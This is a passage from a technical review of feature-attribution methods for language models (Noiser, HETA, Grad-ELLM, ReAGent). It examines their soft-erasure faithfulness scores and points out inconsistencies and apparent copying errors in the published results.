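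The results also depend on the length of the rationale. Vafa and colleagues added each method's top tokens until the model predicted the right word. Rollout's rationales then contained the cue every time but avoided the distractor in only 12% of cases, compared with 36% and 93% in the later study. They averaged 36.9 tokens, which is most of a prompt, while those from the greedy search averaged 7.1. Vafa and colleagues also used a larger GPT-2, fine-tuned to handle missing words, but the difference in length is enough to explain most of the reversal.

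The check assumes that the model relies on the cue and ignores the distractor. Keeping only prompts where the distractor leaves the predicted word unchanged makes this assumption more plausible, but the distractor could still alter the word's probability. Vafa and colleagues also required the prediction to be correct, which helps rule out a model that names the same capital for every country.

Even with these limits, the check casts doubt on what the soft scores measure. ReAGent and averaged attention find the cue and avoid the distractor almost equally often, with results of 0.930 and 0.710 for ReAGent and 0.936 and 0.707 for attention. For the same model and dataset, ReAGent's Soft-NC is 4.009 and attention's is −0.226, which is not significantly different from random. With a natural log, that gap is a factor of about 70. The cue check uses only which tokens rank highest, whereas Soft-NC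 also uses the sizes of the attribution scores, so much of ReAGent's lead over attention probably comes from the sizes.

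## Later comparisons on newer models

Two later papers applied the adapted soft scores to Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi models. Each introduces an attribution method and ranks it first, as *ReAGent* did. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) also tested occlusion, which the 2024 comparison left out. HETA, from Pramanik and colleagues, has higher Soft-NC scores than any method before it, but many of the baseline figures reported with them match numbers published in 2024 for other models.

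### Noiser

Like occlusion, Noiser disturbs one token at a time and measures the fall in the probability of the predicted token. Instead of removing the token, it adds random noise to the embedding. The noise is small enough to leave the prediction unchanged, which should keep the input close to what the model saw in training. The procedure is:

1. Draw a noise vector n, with one normally distributed random number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for each number in an embedding.
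2. For each token i, use binary search to find the largest kᵢ for which adding kᵢ × n to its embedding leaves the predicted token the same.
3. Take the smallest of these limits, k_min.
4. Add k_min × n to each token in turn. The token's score is the resulting fall in probability.

Suppose "LeBron", "plays" and "sport" tolerate noise levels of 0.04, 0.30 and 0.10, so k_min is 0.04. If noise at that level lowers the probability of "basketball" from 0.70 to 0.40 when applied to "LeBron", 0.69 for "plays" and 0.62 for "sport", the scores are 0.30, 0.01 and 0.08.

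Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use ten noise vectors and ten search steps, so a 36-token prompt needs at least several hundred forward passes, compared with 37 for occlusion.

They tested two Qwen2 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, and two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters). The prompts came from LongRA, WikiBio and Known, a set of 1,208 facts with the last word missing. For each model, they kept only the LongRA and Known prompts it completed correctly, which left 140 to 209 from LongRA and 661 to 875 from Known.

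### Results for occlusion and the other older methods

The main results are sums of the log ratios for Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Noiser has the highest sum in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, but a large lead on one score can offset a poor result on the other. An appendix reports the two scores separately, and the table shows their averages over the six models. Zero again means no better than random. Sequential IG is a variant of Integrated Gradients (IG) that changes the input in successive steps.

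| Method | Known: Soft-NC | Known: Soft-NS | LongRA: Soft-NC | LongRA: Soft-NS | WikiBio: Soft-NC | WikiBio: Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Attention rollout | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.59 | −0.11 | 1.79 | 0.17 | 1.34 | 0.18 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.70 | −0.11 | 2.10 | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.36 |
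| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | −0.20 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.11 |
| DeepLift | 0.66 | −0.14 | 2.24 | 0.34 | 1.65 | 0.24 |
| Sequential IG | 0.40 | −0.14 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 1.99 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Occlusion | 0.19 | 0.27 | 2.49 | 0.51 | 2.46 | 1.21 |
| Noiser | 1.50 | 0.31 | 4.47 | 0.60 | 3.94 | 1.64 |

The LongRA averages probably contain a copying error. Eight of the nine older methods have the same scores to four decimal places on both Gemma models, although the smaller model had 209 prompts and the larger had 148. So the averages for those methods probably count one Gemma model twice.

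Occlusion, one of the simplest methods, has the best average Soft-NS of the older methods on all three datasets. It also has the best Soft-NC of this group on LongRA and WikiBio, but it ranks behind LIME and all five gradient-based methods on Soft-NC for Known.

Noiser ranks first because of its Soft-NC scores, which are the highest in all 18 combinations. On Soft-NS, it leads in 9 combinations and occlusion beats it in the other 9. On LongRA with Qwen2-1.5B, Noiser has the worst Soft-NS of all ten methods, −0.96, but still ranks first on the sum of the two scores.

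On Known, the gradient-based methods beat random when the test removes the important tokens but do worse than random when the test keeps them. The classifier attributions on AG News showed the same pattern. This may be because the answer depends on several words together, so damaging one of them spoils the prediction, but keeping that word alone is not enough.

The ranking of the older methods has changed since 2024. IG beat Input×Gradient on all six task averages in *ReAGent*, but here Input×Gradient has the higher summed score on all three datasets. Last-layer attention and rollout remain close to random. Their Soft-NS averages of about 0.3 on LongRA come almost entirely from Qwen2-0.5B, where both score 1.85. Without that model, their averages are 0.02 and −0.01. Every method scores about 1 or more on Qwen2-0.5B, which a low random score on that model would explain better than an improvement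 in all ten methods.

### Does the limit on the noise matter?

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared seven ways of setting the noise level on Known. The average summed score was 1.81 with k_min, 1.72 when they divided the noise by its expected length, and 1.09 when they used k = 1 without searching for a limit. They write that k_min is consistently the best, but dividing by the expected length did better on both Gemma models.

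Even the worst of the seven versions beats every older method on every model. Noise with k = 1 isn't guaranteed to leave the prediction unchanged, yet its average of 1.09 is almost twice that of Input×Gradient, the best older method on Known at 0.59. Limiting the noise raises the score, but Noiser would rank first without the limit. Keeping inputs close to the training data therefore can't explain most of the lead. The distribution of the attribution scores might, since soft erasure depends on their sizes, but Ghasemi Madani and colleagues don't test this or say how they converted each method's scores to the range from 0 to 1.

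### Can another model recover the answer?

The same paper adds a test called answerability, which doesn't use soft erasure. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo, is given the top-scoring 50% of words in a Known prompt and predicts the missing final word. The answerability rate is the share of prompts for which the judge's prediction is correct. The answerability score also adds up the attribution given to the selected words in those prompts.

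| Method | Rate, first guess | Score, first guess | Rate, top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51% | 0.356 | 63% |
| Noiser | 45% | 0.438 | 60% |
| LIME | 39% | 0.278 | 53% |
| Last-layer attention | 31% | 0.168 | 43% |
| Input×Gradient | 31% | 0.226 | 49% |
| DeepLift | 29% | 0.206 | 48% |
| GradientSHAP | 22% | 0.150 | 41% |
| Integrated Gradients | 20% | 0.139 | 41% |
| Sequential IG | 18% | 0.127 | 35% |
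| Attention rollout | 16% | 0.081 | 30% |

Occlusion has the best rate, although Ghasemi Madani and colleagues claim in their conclusion that Noiser does. Occlusion also needed the smallest share of words when they removed the least important ones until the judge failed. LIME came second and Noiser third.

The answerability score depends partly on how much of a method's total attribution falls on the selected half of the words. Dividing score by rate gives about 0.97 for Noiser and 0.70 for occlusion, so Noiser places more of its attribution there. A method could raise its answerability score by exaggerating the differences between its attribution scores, without changing which words it selects, so Noiser's higher score doesn't mean that it picks better words.

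Ghasemi Madani and colleagues rightly call answerability a measure of plausibility. A successful guess shows that the words are informative to the judge, but it doesn't show that the smaller model used them. For example, the judge may know from LeBron James's name alone that he plays basketball, while the smaller model also relied on the word "sport". The paper also has no random baseline, so we can't tell how often a randomly chosen half of the words would be enough.

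### HETA's three parts

HETA stands for Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient itself changes. Pramanik and colleagues combine it with attention and a form of occlusion:

score of token i = Mᵢ × (β × Sᵢ + γ × Iᵢ)

Mᵢ measures the flow of attention from token i to the position that makes the prediction. Like rollout, it tracks attention through the layers, but it also accounts for the size of the value vectors. The M values add up to 1. Because Mᵢ multiplies the rest of the score, a token with almost no flow gets a score near zero, even if masking it changes the output.

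Sᵢ is the second-order sensitivity, which is meant to deal with saturation. In the earlier "really good" example, the output was 8g − 4g² + 3r²g. The part 8g − 4g² is flat at g = 1, but its second derivative is −8. If that output is the quantity to explain, HETA's formula gives S = 8 for "good" and S = 6 for "really".

A real model's Hessian is too large to write out, so HETA estimates Sᵢ by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which doesn't require constructing the whole table. These vectors have +1s and −1s for token i and zeros elsewhere. The formula uses only token i's part of the result, so Sᵢ leaves out second derivatives between different tokens. The omission is strange because Pramanik and colleagues give interactions between tokens as a reason for using the Hessian. An appendix defines Sᵢ differently and includes those derivatives. Second derivatives also miss steady effects.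 In a linear model, for example, they are all zero however much each token matters.

Iᵢ is the change in the next-token distribution when the experimenter masks token i. HETA measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Iᵢ = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every vocabulary token v, where p is the original distribution and q is the distribution after masking. This is occlusion applied to the whole distribution instead of one token's probability. Soft-NC also measures a change in the whole distribution, but uses the Hellinger distance. HETA therefore explains a quantity much closer to the one Soft-NC measures than IG does.

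The main experiments set β and γ to 0.5. If M is 0.4, S is 6 and I is 1.2, the score is 0.4 × (3 + 0.6) = 1.44. The curvature term (3) is five times the masking term (0.6) because the two quantities have different scales and the formula doesn't rescale them.

### HETA's soft scores

Pramanik and colleagues tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Phi-3-Medium (14 billion), Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-3B on the three datasets from *ReAGent*. Their nine baselines include several newer methods. ContextCite fits a linear model to outputs with parts of the context removed, Peering into the Mind of LMs (PML) matches the internal representations of answer and context tokens, and TDD-backward passes internal representations through the model's output layer. The table gives Soft-NC, then Soft-NS, on LongRA.

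| Method | GPT-J | Phi-3 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 1.42 / 0.03 | 1.50 / 0.04 | 1.17 / 0.58 | 1.90 / 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 / 0.45 | 1.95 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 1.20 / 0.14 |
| PML | 2.05 / 0.50 | 2.15 / 0.49 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 2.05 / 0.61 |
| TDD-backward | 1.10 / −0.12 | 1.05 / −0.10 | −0.02 / −0.11 | 1.05 / −0.08 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 / −0.01 | 0.39 / −0.02 | −1.48 / 0.01 | 0.38 / −0.03 |
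| fAML | 0.21 / −0.10 | 0.23 / −0.09 | 0.46 / −0.21 | 0.23 / −0.09 |
| Progressive Inference | 1.35 / 0.28 | 1.30 / 0.25 | 1.20 / 0.24 | 1.30 / 0.25 |
| SEA-CoT | 1.54 / 0.32 | 1.50 / 0.31 | 1.35 / 0.30 | 1.50 / 0.31 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 / 0.37 | 1.66 / 0.38 | 1.55 / 0.36 | 1.66 / 0.38 |
| HETA | 10.3 / 2.31 | 10.8 / 2.35 | 9.9 / 2.60 | 10.1 / 2.50 |

HETA also ranks first on the other two datasets. Its Soft-NC is between 8.6 and 9.5 on TellMeWhy and between 3.7 and 4.2 on WikiBio, and its Soft-NS is between 2.0 and 2.3 on both.

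On GPT-J, ReAGent ranks second in only one of the six columns, Soft-NS on TellMeWhy, although the text describes it as consistently second. PML and IG both beat it on LongRA. IG and rollout often have low Soft-NS scores, but IG scores 0.77 on WikiBio with GPT-J, well above ReAGent's 0.39.

If these are log ratios to a random baseline, as in *ReAGent*, and the logarithm is natural, a value of 10.3 is about 30,000 times the random score. As with ReAGent's smaller ratios, either the random baseline erased almost nothing or a few extreme prompts dominate the average.

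### Do the GPT-J results replicate?

GPT-J appears in both papers, so the results for the three methods they share should be similar.

| Dataset | Method | Soft-NC, 2024 | Soft-NC, HETA paper | Soft-NS, 2024 | Soft-NS, HETA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongRA | Integrated Gradients | 4.885 | 1.87 | 1.923 | 0.45 |
| LongRA | Attention rollout | 0.015 | 0.41 | 0.114 | −0.01 |
| LongRA | ReAGent | 5.477 | 1.68 | 1.764 | 0.37 |
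| TellMeWhy | Integrated Gradients | 1.890 | 1.54 | 0.680 | 0.04 |
| TellMeWhy | Attention rollout | 0.694 | 0.25 | −0.270 | −0.09 |
| TellMeWhy | ReAGent | 4.386 | 1.45 | 0.875 | 0.36 |
| WikiBio | Integrated Gradients | 2.045 | 1.38 | 0.838 | 0.77 |
| WikiBio | Attention rollout | 0.128 | 1.91 | −0.039 | 0.46 |
| WikiBio | ReAGent | 1.885 | 1.22 | 0.384 | 0.39 |

Most of the scores are not consistent between the 2024 results and the later table. ReAGent's Soft-NC on LongRA differs by 3.8 between the two, which is a factor of about 45 if the logarithm is natural. Rollout did not differ significantly from random on any dataset in 2024, but it has the second-highest Soft-NC on WikiBio in the later table.

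Five of the later paper's nine GPT-J baseline rows match averages over all six models in *ReAGent*, so the discrepancy probably doesn't come from different settings, as it usually would. Four of those five rows appear under a different method's name. The Soft-NC values below are for LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio, in that order.

| GPT-J row in the HETA paper | Soft-NC | Six-model average in *ReAGent* | Soft-NC |
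|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 1.42, 1.46, 0.49 | Input×Gradient | 1.423, 1.463, 0.490 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87, 1.54, 1.38 | Integrated Gradients | 1.865, 1.536, 1.384 |
| TDD-backward | 1.10, 1.89, 0.11 | GradientSHAP | 1.101, 1.892, 0.108 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41, 0.25, 1.91 | LIME | 0.412, 0.249, 1.906 |
| fAML | 0.21, 0.05, 0.21 | Attention rollout | 0.209, 0.047, 0.211 |

The 15 Soft-NS values in these rows match too. New measurements on GPT-J could not plausibly reproduce 30 averages that include five other models. The numbers were probably carried over from the older paper and mislabeled, though how this happened is unknown.

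The other models have similar problems. Five of the LongRA rows for Llama-3.1-70B match averages for OPT-6.7B, a model less than a tenth of its size. For example, rollout's score is −1.48 on all three datasets, the same as LIME's average on OPT-6.7B. Four other baselines, including ReAGent, have the same scores for Phi-3 as for Qwen2.5-3B on each of the three datasets.

The IG and rollout rows don't appear to be new measurements of GPT-J, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2024 results. ReAGent's row doesn't match the older paper, which could be due to different settings, most likely the selection of prompts, the number of ReAGent runs and steps, the random baseline, and the conversion of scores to probabilities. Until someone reruns the baselines, HETA's lead over them in this table is not reliable evidence that HETA is more faithful.

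### Paragraphs with a known relevant half

Pramanik and colleagues also built a test from 2,000 paragraphs. The first half of each comes from a story summary in NarrativeQA, and the second half comes from SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting text. A SciQ question follows each paragraph. In their example, the first half describes a woman returning to her village, the second says that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis takes place. A good attribution for the answer, "leaves", should assign more importance to the second half.

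GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking labelled the evidence, and the final labels contain only tokens that both models marked. Two human experts then checked 200 paragraphs. They agreed with about 93% of the tokens in the final labels, and the labels contained about 88% of the tokens the experts had marked. One table caption misleadingly describes the labels as human-annotated.

After the total attribution is scaled to 1, the Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA) score is the attribution on the labelled evidence minus the attribution on the whole irrelevant half. If 0.6 falls on the evidence, 0.1 on the rest of the relevant half and 0.3 on the irrelevant half, DSA is 0.3.

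| Method | GPT-J | Phi-3 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.52 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.34 | −0.41 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| ContextCite | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| SEA-CoT | 2.92 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| ReAGent | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.78 | 3.50 |
| HETA | 4.80 | 4.25 | 5.10 | 4.65 |

HETA's scores are never negative and add up to 1 after scaling, so by this definition DSA can't exceed 1, and a value of 4.80 is impossible. If the reported values come from unscaled attributions, they depend on the size of each method's scores, and multiplying every score by ten would multiply DSA by ten.

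The negative values don't show that IG or rollout failed. Suppose each half has 20 tokens, and three tokens in the relevant half are labelled as evidence. An attribution that gives every token the same score has a DSA of 3/40 − 20/40 = −0.425, which is lower than IG's result on GPT-J. The relevant half always comes second, which favours methods that give high scores to later tokens. Swapping the halves in some paragraphs would have controlled for this. A model may also be able to identify where photosynthesis takes place without using the paragraph, in which case a faithful attribution could give the evidence low scores.

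### Each paper ranks its own method first

ReAGent, Noiser and HETA each came first in the paper that introduced them. Neither the Noiser paper nor the HETA paper compares the two methods, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues left out ReAGent even though they used its code for two attention baselines. The three papers therefore don't show which of the new methods is best.

The new methods were also tuned more than the baselines. Noiser's k_min was chosen using soft scores on Known, one of the datasets in the main comparison, though Noiser would have come first there with the other noise levels too. Pramanik and colleagues tried five pairs of values for β and γ and kept the pair with the best overall results. Neither paper reports a similar search for the older methods, or their basic settings, such as the number of IG steps and LIME samples.

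Ghasemi Madani and colleagues give no margins of error or significance tests, so small differences between the older methods may be noise. The HETA paper reports a standard deviation below 0.06 over three runs. That figure measures how much the average changes when the experiment is repeated, not how much scores vary between prompts, and it can't apply to results carried over from another study.

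HETA's main comparison has no occlusion baseline, but the ablation study, which removes parts of the method, provides a useful substitute because the version with only the masking term I is essentially occlusion. On GPT-J, this version averages 2.23 for Soft-NC and 1.21 for Soft-NS, higher than any baseline's average in the main table. Full HETA averages 9.78 and 2.31 in the same ablation. But its three GPT-J Soft-NC results in the main table average only 7.77, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

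Pramanik and colleagues also ran deletion tests, which remove whole tokens, on GPT-J and LongRA. The average effect of deleting the top-ranked tokens was 0.60 for HETA, 0.59 for GiLOT, another recent method, 0.57 for ReAGent and 0.52 for IG. HETA still ranks first, but its lead over GiLOT and ReAGent is smaller than the reported upper limit of 0.04 on the standard deviation between runs. On the same model and dataset, HETA's Soft-NC is more than 5,000 times ReAGent's if the logarithm is natural.

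## Correcting for how much of the input is kept

Soft erasure uses attribution scores as probabilities, so a method with higher scores on average keeps more of the input in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the necessity test. Both effects tend to raise its faithfulness scores, whether or not it found the right tokens. Huang and Chan proposed corrected scores, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, which adjust every method's attribution scores to the same average before the test. They published their paper in January 2026 and revised it in May, with quite different conclusions about which methods do well.

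### The average score sets the amount of text

If the attribution scores for a text have a mean of ā, the sufficiency test keeps a share ā of the input on average, and the necessity test keeps 1 − ā. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.18, 0.10 and 0.02. The second set is the first divided by five, so the two methods agree on the tokens' relative importance. But the sufficiency test keeps, on average, half of the input for the first method and only a tenth for the second.

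An attribution that scores every token 1 contains no information about which tokens matter, but it gets the maximum score on both tests. The sufficiency test keeps the whole text, so the prediction doesn't change and Soft-NS is 1. The necessity test erases everything, which leaves the zero baseline, so Soft-NC is also 1.

A difference in the mean can't explain every odd result in the earlier comparisons, though, because it should raise both scores or lower both. On AG News, real attributions scored higher than random ones on Soft-NC but lower on Soft-NS, so something else must have contributed.

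### Words kept on IMDb

Huang and Chan measured the effect with Llama on IMDb film reviews, using each method's unadjusted scores. Saliency uses the gradient without multiplying it by the input. Layer Gradient×Activation multiplies a chosen layer's activations by their gradients. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.

| Method | Soft-NS | Soft-NC | Expected words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 0.013 | 62 |
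| Random | 0.132 | 0.005 | 80 |
| Layer Gradient×Activation | 0.091 | 0.006 | 19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 0.005 | 18 |
| DeepLift | 0.087 | 0.006 | 20 |
| Saliency | 0.087 | 0.006 | 21 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.086 | 0.006 | 19 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.052 | 0.004 | 17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 0.004 | 8 |

Random scores keep more than four times as many words as Integrated Gradients (IG), which may be why they seem to give a better explanation. Since evenly spread random scores keep half of a text, the reviews must average about 160 words. IG therefore keeps about 11% of a review and Grad-ELLM about 39%. Across the nine rows, the correlation between words kept and Soft-NS is 0.85.

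Soft-NS depends on more than the amount of text kept. Attention keeps 17 words and IG keeps 18, yet IG's Soft-NS is much higher. The table shows little sign of the same problem in the necessity test. Random should remove about four times as many words as DeepLift, but Random's Soft-NC is slightly lower.

The Soft-NC column is hard to trust. Under the formulas in *ReAGent*, the average Soft-NS and Soft-NC of evenly spread random scores must sum to at least 1, but in this table they sum to 0.137. The necessity figures probably come from a different calculation, so the table is good evidence of the confound only for sufficiency.

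### Raising the scores to a power

The correction chooses a target π and raises every score in a text to the same power α, so that

(1/n) × Σ aᵢ^α = π

Raising a score between 0 and 1 to the power α increases it when α is below 1 and decreases it when α is above 1. The mean score therefore falls steadily as α grows, so at most one α gives the target mean. The soft tests then use the adjusted scores.

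Here are two invented attributions for a text of four tokens, with a target of 0.40:

| Attribution | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| A, with α = 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B, original | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The correction raises the average number of tokens the sufficiency test keeps for A from one to 1.6, the same as for B. A still concentrates on the first token and B on the first two, so a difference in their scores is now much more likely to come from which tokens they weight most heavily.

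Because no single value of π is obviously right, Huang and Chan vary it from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with three randomly perturbed texts at each step. They plot the faithfulness score against π and report the area under the curve (AUC). Each test therefore uses 57 perturbed texts per prediction.

Two methods can have the same area under the curve even if they do well at different values of π. If one method has a π-Soft-NS of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at three increasing values of π, and another has 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, both average 0.4. But the first is better when little of the text remains, and the second is better when most of it does.

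Raising the scores to a power keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the ratios between their scores. In attribution A, the first token scored nine times as high as the second before the correction and three times as high after it. If one method's scores are the squares of another's, the two methods get the same results on the corrected tests. The correction discards some of the information in the sizes of the scores to make the comparison fairer.

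How the scores are converted to the range from 0 to 1 also still matters. Dividing A's original scores by the largest gives 1, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.01. Adjusting these to a mean of 0.40 gives about 1, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.07, instead of 0.90, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10. The two sets of scores have the same ranking and proportions before the correction and the same retained fraction after it, but the tokens' chances of being kept differ.

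Another difficulty is that raising a score to a power doesn't change an exact zero or one, so some target means are out of reach. Min-max scaling always produces at least one of each, so the mean for a ten-token text can't go below 0.1 or above 0.9. A method that gives 40% of the tokens a score of zero can't reach a mean above 0.6. At higher targets it would keep less text than other methods, which is the problem the correction was meant to remove.

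### Whole tokens instead of parts of embeddings

The original definition flips a separate coin for each number in a token's embedding, so it can erase part of a token. For the new scores, Huang and Chan also changed this step, flipping one coin per token to keep or erase the whole token.

Each perturbed text is therefore a hard erasure with a randomly drawn set of tokens. The test is soft only in that the scores determine how often each token is kept over many draws. Zhao and Aletras argued that soft scores are more robust to unfamiliar inputs because they avoid masking whole tokens. That argument doesn't apply to the new version, which brings back the concern about unnatural text that soft erasure was supposed to reduce.

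One advantage of whole-token masking is that "18 words kept" has a clear meaning. An embedding with half its numbers set to zero still points in much the same direction as the original (a cosine similarity of about 0.71, where 1 means the same direction), so the model may recognise the word quite well. A retained fraction of 0.5 can therefore mean a text of damaged but recognisable words under soft masking, but a text with half its words missing under whole-token masking.

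Randomly keeping or dropping whole tokens also adds noise, especially for short texts. Even when two methods keep the same amount of text on average, the amount can vary differently from draw to draw. In the four-token example, A and B both keep 1.6 tokens on average, but A drops all four tokens in about 4% of draws and B does so in about 9%.

The power adjustment doesn't require whole-token masking and would work equally well with the original masking. Because the paper changes the masking as well as adding the adjustment, its results can't show how the adjustment alone would affect the rankings in the earlier papers.

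### Grad-ELLM and the January results

For each predicted token, Grad-ELLM combines two kinds of weight. Gradients show which channels, the numbers in a layer's internal vectors, affect the prediction most. Attention shows how much the model draws on each input token. By default, the method combines results from 32 layers, which is all the layers in Llama-3.1-8B. It can also use a "loosened" form of attention that spreads importance over more tokens than ordinary attention weights do, which makes its heat maps denser.

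The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Huang and Chan sampled 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts from each of IMDb and SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. They also used BoolQ, TellMeWhy and WikiBio. For IMDb, SST2 and BoolQ, the model answered with one word, such as "Positive", and they tested that word. For TellMeWhy and WikiBio, they tested every fifth generated token. They compared whole next-token distributions, as in the earlier work on generators.

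The table shows the average AUC over the five datasets in the January version. Higher is better for both scores.

| Method | Llama: π-Soft-NS | Llama: π-Soft-NC | Mistral: π-Soft-NS | Mistral: π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| DeepLift | 0.339 | 0.906 | 0.335 | 0.399 |
| Saliency | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
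| Integrated Gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
| Layer Gradient×Activation | 0.328 | 0.793 | 0.334 | 0.399 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 |

The correction was supposed to remove the unfair advantage of dense attributions such as Random, but Random still ranks second on both scores with Llama and first on π-Soft-NC with Mistral. Across the individual datasets, only 18 of the seven older methods' 140 results are better than Random's. With Mistral, no method beats Random on π-Soft-NC on any dataset. Grad-ELLM beats Random on π-Soft-NS in all ten combinations of model and dataset, but in only three on π-Soft-NC.

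Some of the older methods are near duplicates. Input×Gradient and Layer Gradient×Activation have almost identical π-Soft-NS results on every dataset, as expected if the chosen layer is the embedding layer, because the two calculations are then the same. The 140 results are therefore weaker evidence against the older methods than 140 independent results would be.

The January paper attributes Random's success with Mistral to the model's sliding-window attention and grouped-query attention, which may make it rely on words spread across the text. This isn't convincing, because Llama-3.1-8B also uses grouped-query attention, and the original Mistral-7B's window of 4,096 tokens is far longer than a typical review. The explanation also leaves out Random's second place with Llama.

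Another reason the averages for π-Soft-NC with Llama are unreliable is that Soft-NC can exceed 1, and some scores are well above it. Random scores 2.381 on BoolQ but 0.318 on SST2, so BoolQ contributes far more to its average. Value Zeroing has the lowest score on four datasets and the highest, 2.396, on WikiBio. Without BoolQ, its average would be the best of all nine rows.

The corrected figures are also inconsistent with the uncorrected ones. Random's scores already average 0.5, so the correction leaves them almost unchanged at π = 0.5. Its corrected curve for IMDb should therefore have a midpoint value close to its uncorrected Soft-NS of 0.132. If keeping more words never lowers the average score, the area under that curve can't exceed about 0.54, even if the score jumps to 1 just above the midpoint, but the January figure for Random on IMDb is 0.557. The two sets of results probably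 come from different calculations, so comparing their sizes would be a mistake.

One negative IMDb review begins by saying there is "very little positive" to say about the film. Grad-ELLM highlights the whole phrase, while attention highlights only "positive". With π at 0.1, their π-Soft-NS scores are 0.37 and 0.15. Keeping "positive" without "very little" could easily push the model towards the wrong answer, so attention's low score makes sense. But Saliency scores 0.26 despite missing the phrase completely, so an explanation that looks worse to a reader can score higher.

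### Deletion and insertion

The January version also includes two older tests, deletion and insertion, which compare the methods only by how they rank the tokens. Deletion removes the most important tokens first, 5% at a time, and records how often the predicted class changes. Insertion adds the most important tokens first, and fewer changes are better in this test. Every method removes or adds the same number of tokens at each step, so these tests don't have the problem that π is meant to solve.

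These are the areas under the curves for Llama:

| Method | IMDb: deletion (higher is better) | SST2: deletion (higher is better) | IMDb: insertion (lower is better) | SST2: insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.273 | 0.376 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.269 | 0.358 | 0.092 | 0.158 |
| Grad-ELLM, ordinary attention | 0.266 | 0.364 | 0.093 | 0.169 |
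| Grad-ELLM, loosened attention | 0.224 | 0.328 | 0.120 | 0.189 |
| DeepLift | 0.202 | 0.328 | 0.119 | 0.172 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.177 | 0.306 | 0.110 | 0.177 |
| Saliency | 0.174 | 0.294 | 0.132 | 0.189 |
| Random | 0.184 | 0.310 | 0.170 | 0.224 |

Value Zeroing is the best method in every column, although it has the lowest average π-Soft-NS. Random is clearly the worst at insertion, although it comes second on π-Soft-NS. With Mistral, attention has the best average on both tests, and Random is again the worst at insertion. With Llama, IG and Saliency do slightly worse than Random at deletion but better at insertion, so even tests that use only the ranking give conflicting results for them.

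Huang and Chan attribute Grad-ELLM's lower ranking to its dense heat maps, in which many tokens have similar scores and a little noise can change their order. The table partly supports this, because Grad-ELLM does better with ordinary attention than with loosened attention. Huang and Chan also suggest that Value Zeroing does poorly on the soft tests because its scores are related to changes in the predicted probability. But that would normally be a reason to expect good results, and Value Zeroing actually measures changes in internal representations.

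If the January results are correct, the disagreement over Value Zeroing is hard to explain any other way. Raising scores to a power doesn't change the ranking, and the corrected tests mask whole tokens, as deletion does. A ranking that works well for deletion and insertion should therefore usually beat random choice in the soft tests too. But on IMDb with Llama, Value Zeroing's π-Soft-NS is 0.398, below Random's 0.557. Scores of exactly zero could be part of the cause, because they would stop a method from reaching the higher values of π, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

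### What changed in the May revision

In January, Huang and Chan claimed that Grad-ELLM consistently outperformed the other methods, but in their own tables Random beat it on π-Soft-NC with Mistral on all five datasets. In the revised abstract, they more cautiously claim strong results for Grad-ELLM on π-Soft-NC and say that no method dominates on π-Soft-NS.

Grad-ELLM's stronger score switched between the two versions. In January it led on π-Soft-NS with both models and was weaker on π-Soft-NC. The revision replaces the January results, so the tables above are better treated as a record of how unstable these comparisons can be than as the current ranking.

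Random's ranking also changed. In the January results, Grad-ELLM and Random had the two densest attributions in the IMDb table and took the top two places on that dataset after the correction, which suggested that a dense attribution would automatically do well. The revision describes Random as dense and nearly uniform but poor on the corrected scores, and argues from this that density doesn't guarantee a good score.

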